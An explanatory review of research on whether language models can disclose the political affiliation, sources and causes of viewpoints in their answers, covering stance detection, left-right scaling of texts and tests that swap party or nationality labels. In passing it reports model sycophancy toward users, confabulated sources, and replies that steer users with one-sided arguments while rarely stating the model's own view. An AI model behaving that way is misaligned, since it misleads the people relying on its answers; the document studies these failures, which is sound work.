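# Can language models reliably disclose where the viewpoints in their answers come from?

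## What would it mean for a model to disclose where a viewpoint comes from?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People ask such models about taxes, immigration, housing and history, and the answers often take or report a position. Some answers also include a statement about where the position comes from, such as the name of the camp that holds it, a link to a document, or a remark that the model itself leans one way. This section uses "viewpoint lineage" to mean what such statements cover. It has three parts: the position's affiliation (the party, camp or school of thought that holds it), its sources, and its causal origin (whatever in the model's training or instructions produced the answer).

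Researchers have no established term for disclosing where a viewpoint comes from, and no single field studies it. Some groups try to identify which side a text is on, while others check citations, question models about themselves, or trace outputs back to training documents. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two communities use the word "attribution" for separate techniques. Specialists in language processing use it for finding a document that supports an output, while specialists in training data use it for finding the documents that influenced the model to produce that output. The evidence on where viewpoints come from is therefore spread across several literatures, and a good result in one does not carry over to another.

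### How an answer comes about

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model answers questions the way they want, partly by giving it example answers to imitate and partly by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. What the model can then state without looking anything up is called its parametric knowledge, and the weights contain no index of the pages each fact came from.

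Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and places passages from them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt also contains the user's question, the earlier conversation and usually a system prompt, which consists of instructions that the service's operator writes and users seldom see. Any of these can change the answer.

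Two failures matter for lineage, sycophancy and confabulation. A model is sycophantic when it shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want, as when a landlord and a tenants' organiser ask the same question and get different verdicts. It confabulates when it gives a fluent, sincere-sounding account of a source or reason that was not the real one. Psychiatrists use "confabulation" for patients who fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive, and the word implies no intent to deceive here either.

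### Three claims in one answer

Suppose a user asks about rent control, and the model replies that it reduces housing supply. The reply labels this "the mainstream economists' view" and cites *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* by Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019). It ends by claiming that the model favours this view because most of the economics writing in its training data argues that way. The label, the citation and the closing sentence each make a claim about where the view comes from, separate from the claim about housing.

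The label is a claim about people, so it is true if most economists hold the view, regardless of what the model read. We can test it by asking economists, as the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly does. Its *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* describes a poll of its US panel on a Biden administration proposal to cap yearly rent rises at 5% for landlords with more than 50 units. Weighted by the respondents' confidence, 72% agreed that the cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments to rent over ten years, and 7% disagreed. In a later poll, *Housing in New York*, 33 of the 41 economists who voted agreed that a four-year rent freeze on the city's rent-stabilized apartments would substantially deter private housing investment, two disagreed, and six were uncertain.

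So the label "mainstream" is fair, within limits. The panel comes mostly from a handful of leading American universities, and neither question concerned rent control in general or the total stock of housing. Some economists also dissent, such as Paul (2025) of Rutgers University in *Economists Are Rethinking Rent Control*, so "mainstream" is more accurate than "economists agree."

The citation is a claim about a document. One simple test of it is to put "according to this source" in front of the sentence and ask whether the result still holds, a method that Worledge and colleagues attribute to earlier researchers. Here it holds only partly, because the paper supports a narrower claim. Diamond and colleagues used a 1994 change in San Francisco law to compare landlords, and found that those who came under rent control cut their supply of *rental* housing by 15%, by selling to owner-occupants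 and redeveloping buildings. A flat sold to its new occupant has left the rental market, but it is still housing.

A review would be a better source. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, counted 16 studies of the effect on supply, of which 12 found a reduction, three found no effect and one found an increase. It also matters which version the model cites. The abstract of the journal article it summarizes, *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024), mentions "a wide range of adverse effects" but does not name supply among them. A reader who opens only the abstract therefore cannot confirm the claim about supply.

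The remark about the model's leaning is a counterfactual claim about what caused this answer. It implies that the model would have answered differently if its training data had contained different economics writing. To test that, a researcher would have to change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes, or estimate the influence of particular training documents. Polls of economists and housing studies can't test it.

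Worledge and colleagues fit the search for supporting documents and the search for causes into one formula, which shows how far they differ. An attribution set is

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z, s) \mid z \in Z,\ s \in D,\ v(z, s) \ge \alpha\}$$

where *z* is a piece of the model's output, *s* is a document from a collection *D*, *v* is a function that scores the link between the two, and *α* is the score at which a link counts. To find support, *v* measures whether the document backs the statement, and *D* can be any library, including works that the model never met in training. To find causes, *D* is the training data and *v* measures how much the document influenced the output. The two searches can return entirely different documents, since methods for estimating influence sometimes flag training texts whose content has nothing to do with the answer. Affiliation does not fit the formula at all,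 because it links a position to a group of people and not to a document.

Each part of the rent-control answer can therefore be true while the others are false. For example, the label could be correct because most economists do hold the view. But the model might have made up the title of the paper it cites, and it might have favored that view because the user mentioned in passing that they own three flats.

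The citation can also be the only accurate part of the disclosure. The model writes "rental housing in San Francisco", which matches the paper. But the label is out of date because the profession has changed its mind since the model's training ended, and the leaning came from a system prompt in which a property company asked for market-friendly answers.

The causal remark can also be the only true one. Suppose the training data did lean that way and produced the answer, but the data were old, economists have since changed their views, and the cited paper is about evictions. The causal remark then also explains why the label is wrong.

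The three statements about where the view comes from don't show whether the claim about housing is true. All three could be correct in a city where rent control left supply unchanged, as it did in three of the 16 studies.

### Why ask about origins at all

If knowing where a viewpoint comes from does not settle whether it is true, readers need another reason to want that information. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the word "bias", which means deviation from a standard. A hiring system has a standard because the law names the characteristics that must not affect the decision. An open conversation about housing policy has no such standard, so calling an answer biased does not specify what it deviates from. The paper instead proposes "positionality", a term from feminist philosophy for the idea that people know and speak from a particular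 position and should acknowledge it.

On this account, a neutral tone is itself a position. In the rent-control answer, "Rent control reduces housing supply" reads like a textbook and contains no "I think". But Diamond and colleagues also found that rent control lowered displacement from San Francisco, and Kholodilin counted 65 studies of controlled rents, 56 of which found that the policy lowers them, as intended. Mentioning only supply means choosing which effect counts, and no single word in the answer reveals that choice.

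Murray-Rust and colleagues also argue that absorbing so many people's writing does not make a model speak from everywhere. Developers sampled that writing into one corpus, particular raters shaped the responses, a company wrote the specification and an operator wrote the system prompt. They call the result "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". They say that each of these layers, along with retrieval and the conversation itself, affects the final position, so their list shows where a viewpoint's causes can lie. They find few statements from operators about the layers' combined effect, and note that operators mostly conceal their system prompts.

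One objection is that a model is not a person and cannot answer for a position. One reply is that readers treat its output as speech anyway, and give it more credit than it deserves, so it is worth asking where that speech comes from. This seems right, but the argument is conceptual, and a model can have a position without being able to report it.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought this inquiry misplaced, arguing in the 1960 lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* that "origins or pedigrees have in any case little bearing upon truth". On this view, someone who doubts a newspaper's report that the Prime Minister is returning early to London does best to ring the Prime Minister's office, because tracing who told the newspaper, and who told them, only raises more questions. Likewise, the reader of the rent-control answer should look at the housing studies and ignore the label. Popper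 made an exception for history, where testing an assertion does mean going back to sources. The exception matters here because a statement about what caused a model's answer is a historical claim about a single event.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that judging an argument regardless of who makes it suits proofs and transparent demonstrations, which a reader can inspect directly. But most of what language models handle is testimony, where the speaker's identity, the position they would be expected to take, and what they stand to lose by speaking are all evidence. A conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax is stronger evidence than the same argument from a group expected to support one.

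The Institute of Economic Affairs in London, for example, published Kholodilin's summary. It describes its papers as promoting discussion of "the role of markets in solving economic and social problems", and states that the views are the author's own. Readers would expect a finding against rent control from such a publisher, so the same counts would be more striking from a tenants' union. Loi adds that a judgement about the source should stay separate from the judgement of the argument, and the counts can still be checked. Popper's advice is better for readers who will open the 16 studies, which hardly anyone who asks a chatbot a question will do.

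### What counts as reliable

A disclosure can be good in one respect and useless in another, so a single score will not do.

Checking whether a disclosure is accurate requires evidence from outside the model, such as a poll of economists for a label that attributes a view to them, or the text of a paper for a citation. For claims about what caused an answer, such evidence rarely exists unless researchers plant the cause themselves, for example by slipping a hint into the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it.

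An accuracy figure means little without the best constant guess beside it. Suppose a test asks a model to state what each of Kholodilin's 16 supply studies found. A program that prints "reduction" every time gets 12 right, or 75%, without reading anything. On the 26 studies of residential mobility, 25 of which found a reduction, the same trick scores 96%. One way to correct for this is to compute

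$$g = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *b* is that of the constant guess. A model that gets 14 of the 16 right has an accuracy of 87.5% and a *g* of 0.5, so it has removed half of the errors that the guess leaves.

A disclosure is stable if irrelevant changes to the prompt don't change it. The label should stay the same when a user writes "rent regulation" instead of "rent control", or mentions owning flats, since neither affects what economists think. The causal remark is different, because if mentioning the flats changed the answer, an accurate remark about the cause has to change too. Stability counts only alongside accuracy, since a program that always prints the same label is perfectly stable.

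A disclosure is faithful if the source or reason it states is what actually produced the answer. This applies to citations as well as causal explanations, since a cited passage can support a sentence without having influenced it. The usual test is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the cause mattered, but an unchanged answer doesn't rule the cause out, because something else in the prompt or the weights may have been enough to produce it.

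A disclosure can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examined replies that pushed against a user's stated leaning, through one-sided criticism or one-sided praise of the opposing side, and recorded whether they also stated the model's own view. They rarely did, though Anthropic's Sonnet stated one in 43% of such replies, which shows that disclosure is possible. The replies that disclosed a view steered at least as strongly as those that didn't.

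The last standard is that a model should say "I don't know" when it can't identify a source. The Clark Center lets its economists answer "uncertain", and a model needs the same option when a view belongs to no recognisable group. A model that always gave that answer would never be wrong, so a fair test reports both the share of questions the model attempts and its accuracy on those. For the causal remark in the rent-control answer, "I don't know" may well be the most accurate response, because a model's weights don't record which texts shaped them.

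## Can models tell which political side a text is on?

A model has to work out which way a text leans before it can say which camp holds a position. Researchers have tested this ability heavily because they can compare a model's answers with those of people who read the same text. One test is stance detection, in which the model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. The other is position scaling, in which it places the text on a numerical scale, such as left to right from 0 to 100.

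### How researchers score stance detection

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write the task as

$$\hat{y} = f(t, u), \qquad \hat{y} \in \{\text{favour}, \text{against}, \text{neutral}\}$$

where *u* is the text, *t* is the target and *ŷ* is the label the model chooses. The target can be a thing, such as rent control, or a whole claim, such as "rent control reduces housing supply". The choice matters, because "Landlords will sell up if this passes" opposes rent control but supports the claim. "Neutral" covers texts that take no side and texts that are about something else.

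Researchers then compare the model's labels with labels from human readers. Suppose a model labels 100 posts about rent control, with these invented results:

| Human label | Model: favour | Model: against | Model: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Against | 2 | 36 | 2 | 40 |
| Neither | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

The model matches the human label on 74 of the 100 posts, so its accuracy is 74%. Precision is the share of the model's "favour" labels that are right, here 30 of 36, or 0.83. Recall is the share of the truly favourable posts that the model finds, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

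$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives F1 scores of 0.79 for "favour", 0.82 for "against" and 0.44 for "neither". Macro-averaged F1 (macro-F1) is the plain average of the three, 0.68, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that always answered "against" would have an accuracy of 40% but a macro-F1 of 0.19, because it would score zero on the other two labels.

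Some contests average the scores for only the "favour" and "against" labels. On that measure, the same answers from the same model score 0.80. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they average over the same labels.

### Current scores

Li and colleagues tested several 2026 models on two public test sets without giving them any examples. VAST has 3,006 English texts on a wide range of targets. ZS-CSD has 2,584 Chinese records, mostly replies in online conversations, where the model has to read the earlier turns to understand the last one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached a macro-F1 of 78.1 out of 100 on VAST and 73.6 on ZS-CSD, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reached 74.5 and 72.4. The best system in the 2025 paper that introduced ZS-CSD scored 43.8 on it. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and newer models exist, so these scores may understate what models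 can now do.

GPT-5.6 mislabelled about 655 of the Chinese records, but it confused "favour" with "against" in only 35 of them. Nearly all its other errors involved the neutral label. Such a model is therefore more likely to assign a side to a neutral text, or label a partisan text neutral, than to place a text on the opposite side.

That pattern does not hold for every model. Jev, a commercial system that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, tied with GPT-5.6 on the single English texts in VAST. But its good score did not carry over to the Chinese conversations, where it had to judge replies in an argument and confused the two sides 373 times.

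All five models that Li and colleagues prompted also did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's score fell from 78.0 to 70.7. A claim can contain a negation or a condition, which the model has to track while working out what the speaker thinks. Viewpoint labels usually concern claims, so the lower figure is more relevant.

The highest recent scores come from a contest on Arabic tweets. In *StanceEval 2026*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) gave teams labelled tweets on vaccines, digital services and women's empowerment, then tested their entries on new topics. The top score was 0.899 on tweets about women driving and 0.940 on tweets about electric cars and a three-term school year. Untrained older models, which the organisers ran for comparison, scored about 0.74.

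Those scores average the results for only the "favour" and "against" labels. When "none" is included, the two winners' scores drop to 0.665 and 0.879. Some entrants also had help that an ordinary user lacks. The winner on the topic of women driving took a vote among six language models and used published leaderboard scores to work out where its errors lay. Another team adjusted its answers to fit the known number of tweets with each label.

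Oddly, the targets furthest from the training topics got the higher scores. The organisers suggest, but could not confirm, that these texts were easier. About 70% of the tweets on the school year opposed it, often bluntly, whereas tweets on women driving were evenly split and used more irony and more conditions. Indirect wording seems to matter more than an unfamiliar topic.

### Texts that models misread

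Albalawi and colleagues found that the contest's most common error was assigning a side to a text that took none, such as a headline or a factual report about a new rule. Irony also caused errors. Some Saudi users oppose a policy by congratulating the people who made it or offering a pious blessing, and systems that relied on the positive words marked these users as supporters.

Other tweets never mentioned their target. Someone who writes about strain on the power grid and the price of new batteries may be arguing against electric cars. Dialect also caused problems, especially for smaller models trained mainly on formal Arabic. The organisers identified these categories by reading outputs, without a systematic count, so we can't tell how often each problem occurs.

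Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, tried to measure this kind of difficulty. They had a model rate each text from 0 to 4 on seven sources of trouble:

- whether the text names the target
- whether it is mainly about the target
- how indirectly it speaks
- how much background knowledge it needs
- how much it depends on an earlier conversation
- whether the correct label is itself debatable
- whether its emotional tone clashes with its stance, as in irony

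Their index combines the average rating with the highest one:

$$\text{SICI} = 0.65 \times \frac{\text{mean}}{4} + 0.35 \times \frac{\text{max}}{4}$$

The index includes the second term because one severe obstacle can be enough to make a reader fail. For example, a sarcastic post with ratings of 1, 1, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4 has a mean of 2 and a maximum of 4, which gives an index of 0.675.

On English tweets, GPT-4o mini was right about 86% of the time when the index was between 0.1 and 0.2, 52% between 0.6 and 0.7, and 38% above 0.8. Its errors on easier texts tended to be labeling them as opposed when they weren't. On the hardest texts, it answered "none" 75% of the time, often when the writer did have a view.

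Niu and Zhang then tried 15 remedies on the hardest tweets, including worked examples, background from Wikipedia and debates between copies of the model. Most of these reduced one kind of error but increased another. Encouraging the model to infer a stance made it invent more stances, while urging caution made it miss more. The models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old, and no human checked the difficulty ratings. But GPT-5.6's trouble with the neutral label in the Chinese conversations suggests that telling neutral texts from those that take a side is still the hard part.

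There is less evidence from outside American politics, and most of it concerns weaker models. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested models on Bangla news. Most of them recognised articles critical of the government but struggled with neutral ones, and tended to label ambiguous articles as leaning towards the government. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) compared Microsoft's small phi-4 model with two people labelling sentences about the war in Ukraine. The two people agreed with each other on 86% of sentences, and the model agreed with each of them on 70% to 73%.

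### Placing a text on a scale

Unlike a three-way label, position scaling can show that one speech is further left than another. In the standard method, a researcher gives the model a text and asks it to score the text between two named extremes, or to decline if the text is off topic. The researcher repeats the question or puts it to several models, averages the answers, and compares the averages with placements by experts or ordinary readers.

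Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, showed that models can be good at placing texts on a left-right scale. Their prompt asked the model to score a text from 0 ("Extremely left") to 100 ("Extremely right"), or to answer "NA" if it had no political content. For long documents, they scored each sentence separately and averaged the numerical scores. If five sentences score 20, 30, NA, 70 and NA, the document's position is 40. Counting each NA as 50 would move it to 44, closer to the centre, even though those two sentences have no political content.

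They tested the method on four kinds of material:

- 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, which about 20 people each had rated without knowing the author
- US senators, whom they placed by averaging 100 tweets each and compared with the senators' voting records
- 18 British party manifestos from 1987 to 2010, which political scientists had coded sentence by sentence
- 36 speeches in ten languages from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies, which crowd workers had coded in translation

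The best models' correlations with these benchmarks were above 0.90. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For single tweets, the best models were as accurate as the average of four or more human raters. Le Mens and Gallego also chose tweets from after GPT-4's training data ended, so at least GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

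In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the manifesto and speech tests with newer models. The table shows their correlations beside those Le Mens and Gallego published for GPT-4o.

| Texts | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, economic policy | 0.98 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Manifestos, social policy | 0.94 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Speeches on coal subsidies | 0.93 | 0.947 | 0.905 |

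Ranking whole documents from a well-studied party system no longer requires a leading model. GPT-6 Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and Qwen3.8-27B is small enough for a researcher to run locally.

Labels on a chatbot's answers may not be as accurate, for two reasons. First, a manifesto has hundreds of sentences, so errors on single sentences largely cancel out in the average, but a chatbot's answer may be only one paragraph long. Second, a correlation shows only whether the parties' order and relative spacing are right, so a model that placed every party 15 points too far to the right would still have a correlation of 1.

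*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) shows how large that second gap can be. A panel of models scored manifestos from the 2024 European elections on environmental protection and climate change. Across 25 parties, its rankings correlated at 0.82 and 0.86 with those of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate the positions of European parties. But for the 23 parties with a known spread of expert opinion, the panel's score fell within one standard deviation of the experts' average only 57% of the time on environmental protection and 39% on climate. Such a panel could therefore report fairly safely that a party is greener than its rivals, but not exactly how green it is.

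Le Mens and Gallego themselves warn against skipping validation in a new setting because their correlations were high.

### Twenty-two models score *Question Time*

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, tested much shorter texts. They used 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other guests answer questions from an audience. The debates had already been divided into 23,228 arguments. Each of 22 models scored every argument from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or answered "NA" if the argument had no political content. Each model did this five times because its answers could vary even at settings meant to prevent that.

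People in Britain then checked the results in two tasks. In the first, 600 crowd workers marked 1,000 arguments as political or not, with three workers judging each one. The researchers had chosen 800 arguments on which a group of 12 models was confident and 200 on which it was not.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

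Agreement among the crowd workers was only 0.305. Agreement among the models was higher, at 0.485 overall. It was 0.578 on the arguments where the models were confident and −0.048 on those where they were uncertain. A typical model's agreement with the human labels was 0.424 on the confident arguments. The paper's abstract gives 0.578 as the agreement between humans and models, but its results section gives it as the agreement among the models.

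The second task dealt with left and right. From the arguments that all three people had called political, the researchers picked 100 and formed 934 pairs. They asked 936 crowd workers which argument in a pair was more left-wing, or which was more right-wing, and collected six judgements per pair. To turn these choices into a ranking they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a hidden position *θᵢ* and assumes that

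$$P(i \text{ is further right than } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

If two arguments have the same position, each choice is equally likely. If one is a unit further right, people should pick it about 73% of the time. The software then finds the positions that best fit all the choices.

The rankings from the "more left-wing" and "more right-wing" questions agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.889. The models never saw the pairs, so the researchers derived the models' rankings from their 0 to 100 scores. Single models' agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, and pooling the models gave about 0.80. On the pairs where both people and models were confident, the best single model reached 0.86, the figure in the abstract.

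The models did much worse at judging which of two individual arguments was further right. The best macro-F1 was 0.645, against 0.5 for a baseline with no information. So the models recovered a rough order among 100 clearly political arguments, but often failed to order a given pair as people did.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to rate single items than to compare them. Earlier psychological research supports this, but the study doesn't test it cleanly because its two tasks used different questions. In the single-item task, people judged whether an argument was political, while in the comparison task they judged which argument was further left or right. No one scored the arguments from 0 to 100, so the study can't show whether a model's scores on that scale are accurate. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

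Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that when models score texts directly, the scores cluster on a few numbers. When asked to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, one Llama model gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Having the models compare pairs of texts produced better measurements than asking for direct scores.

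Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, worked better still. If a model gives a 60% probability to a 6 and 40% to an 8, the weighted score is 6.8, while a plain answer would be 6. Licht and colleagues measured fear of immigration, negativity and grandstanding rather than left-right position, but the bunching is a reason to distrust a single round number on any scale.

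### How far people agree

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree on the labels. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as supporting a proposal, opposing it, neutral or unclear, and all four agreed on only 15. Most of their disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the sides, and GPT-5.6's most common errors were also of this kind. In *TikStance* (Zhang, Niu and Zhang, 2026), trained annotators labeled TikTok comments about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Their agreement (alpha) was between 0.72 and 0.74, even after they had reviewed the items they disagreed on.

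Unreliable human ratings put a limit on the score that even a perfect model can get. If a benchmark has reliability *ρ*, and its errors are random, the highest correlation to expect is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

For the congressional tweets, Le Mens and Gallego report a reliability of 0.92 overall but 0.80 among tweets by Democrats. The ceilings on a model's correlation with the ratings are therefore about 0.96 and 0.89. A model that reaches 0.89 on the Democrats' tweets may have no room left to improve on that benchmark. It could exceed the ceiling only by luck or by making the same errors as the raters.

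The errors may not be random, though. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech, and ideology also affected which posts annotators marked as speculation. Those labels are about harm, not stance, but if stance labels vary in the same way, the "correct" answer depends partly on which annotators the researchers hired. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, treats such disagreement as information about the text instead of noise to remove. For viewpoint labels, that would mean reporting when readers disagree about a text.

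Agreement among models cannot replace human judgement. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place parties in the Middle East and North Africa on political scales, and the models agreed with an alpha of about 0.87. But Gara points out that models trained on overlapping text can share a mistake, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

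### Why the side does not settle the camp

A single left-right score also leaves out much of what separates political camps. Suppose a manifesto promises to nationalise the railways and cut immigration sharply. It might score 15 on economic policy and 85 on social policy, and the average of 50 would make it look moderate. Le Mens and Gallego scored manifestos on these two dimensions separately. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) also uses two scales, a general left-right index and one running from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist politics.

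In some countries even two scales are too few. Gara uses sixteen for the Middle East and North Africa, because a party's views on religion in government, relations with Israel and the Palestinian question do not fit on a single left-right scale. Gara leaves an entry blank when a scale does not apply to a party, such as pan-Arabism for a Jewish-Israeli party, because a zero would record the party as centrist. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) instead compares governing politicians with opposition politicians within each country.

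Even a correct stance label on a single issue can fail to show which political side a text is on. Two articles might oppose the same free-trade agreement for different reasons. One argues that companies will move their factories to countries with weak unions, and that foreign investors will be able to sue governments over labour laws. The other argues that the agreement hands power from the national parliament to foreign judges and opens the border to more migrant workers. A stance detector would be right to label both "against", but the first article sounds like the left and the second like the nationalist right. The label does not record the reasons that distinguish them. A model could therefore get every label right on a test like VAST and still be unable to tell which side a text is on.

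A third article might say only that the agreement will close the local steelworks. Critics on the left and on the right both say this, so the text doesn't show which side it comes from. The prompt that Le Mens and Gallego used for tweets has no separate answer for this case. "NA" is for texts without political content, so a score near 50 could mean that the writer is a centrist, has mixed views, or can't be placed on either side. Most readers would check who wrote the article, but adding a party's name to a text can itself change the label a model gives it.

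## Does the label change when the name on the text changes?

A model may place a text by its wording, by its author's name, or by both. To separate these, researchers use a swap test. They keep the text fixed, change only the stated author, and see whether the model's judgment moves. If *y* is the judgment written as a number, such as −1 for against, 0 for neutral and +1 for favour, the average effect of a name over *n* texts is

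$$\Delta_{\text{name}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{i,\text{name}} - y_{i,\text{no name}}\right)$$

Every text appears both with and without the name, so differences between texts can't explain the result. But Δ is an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If adding a party's name changes 20 labels out of 100 from neutral to favour and another 20 from neutral to against, Δ is zero even though 40 labels changed.

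### Austrian statements under four party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested party cues, which are party names attached to statements. They used material from a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who had collected 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed the party labels. Ten human coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral/unclear towards immigration. A coder might see "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" with no party named, or the same sentence beginning "We Greens". The other versions named the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) and the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ).

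Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave four models the same instructions and all five versions of every statement, for 1,000 labels per model. They ran everything ten times and kept each model's most common answer for each version. The table shows their regression coefficients converted to odds ratios. A value of 2 means the name doubles the odds of a more favourable label, and 0.5 means it halves them.

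| Party named | Human coders | Four models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| SPÖ | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| ÖVP | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| FPÖ | 0.45 | 0.06 |

People reacted only to the names of the Greens and the FPÖ; their figures for the two centrist parties are statistically indistinguishable from 1. The models reacted to all four names, each time in the direction of the party's reputation.

The models probably leaned on the party names more than people did, but perhaps not by as much as the table suggests. In the published paper's most cautious calculation, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the FPÖ's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The human study found a 22-point effect for the Greens, but it adjusted for differences between statements, which this calculation did not. With the same adjustment, the models' figure was 45.6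 points, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) reported in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, an earlier draft. The table may still exaggerate the difference, because odds like those it shows grow when raters are more consistent, and taking the most common of ten answers makes a model very consistent.

The models also differed in how they reacted to party names. Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 reacted more strongly to the Greens' name than people or OpenAI's models did. When the text named the FPÖ, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than people to choose "negative", though both were also more negative than people when the text named no party. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that did not become more negative when the text named the ÖVP.

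Names mattered most when the wording was open to interpretation. When GPT-4o had called a statement neutral with no name attached, adding the SPÖ's name changed its answer to "positive" 18% of the time and never to "negative". Human coders who changed their minds in that situation switched to "positive" and "negative" about equally often.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, but the names still changed the labels about as much as before. But on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, where the parties had no well-known positions, naming one party had the same effect as naming another. This suggests that the models were filling in what they expected each party to think about immigration.

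### Spanish leaders and simulated voters

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent swap test using X posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. They removed the leaders' and parties' names from 1,075 posts, then showed each post to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, under each leader's name and with no name. The model played 791 invented people with different values and reported whether each person would support the post, reject it or stay neutral.

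On the scale from −1 to +1, naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Between 65% and 70% of the answers stayed the same. Sánchez and Feijóo had the same average effect, but characters who placed themselves on the left lowered their support more when the text named Feijóo (0.12, against 0.05 for Sánchez), while those on the right lowered it more when the text named Sánchez (0.13, against 0.05 for Feijóo). On corruption, every name lowered support in every group.

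This measures how simulated voters react, a different task from labelling a text, but it shows that a model released in 2025 still responds to names. Some of the effect may come from odd pairings, such as a post attacking the government under the prime minister's name. The drop was 0.07 to 0.09 when the displayed name was the real author's, and 0.15 to 0.23 when the name clearly didn't fit the post.

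The extra penalty for Abascal is consistent with a 2026 audit that Yeste and colleagues cite. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu varied only the name across 1.9 billion data points and found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

### "A person from China"

Party names could plausibly affect a label because parties have known positions on immigration, whereas a nationality tells a reader much less about what someone thinks. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether nationality still affects how models judge a text. The study had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short texts on 24 topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every text from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, giving 192,000 judgments.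 One condition gave no source. The others attributed the text to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

With no source, the models mostly agreed with each other's texts, and average scores were usually above 90%. Attributing a text to "a person from China" lowered the scores of all four models. DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points across all topics. On politics and international relations, the drops from the unattributed condition were:

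| Model | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

The effect varied by topic. It did not appear on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with a text when it was attributed to "a person from China". On healthcare, texts attributed to American authors lost points instead, mainly with Grok 2. Scores without a source were already close to the maximum, so the experiment could detect falls more easily than rises.

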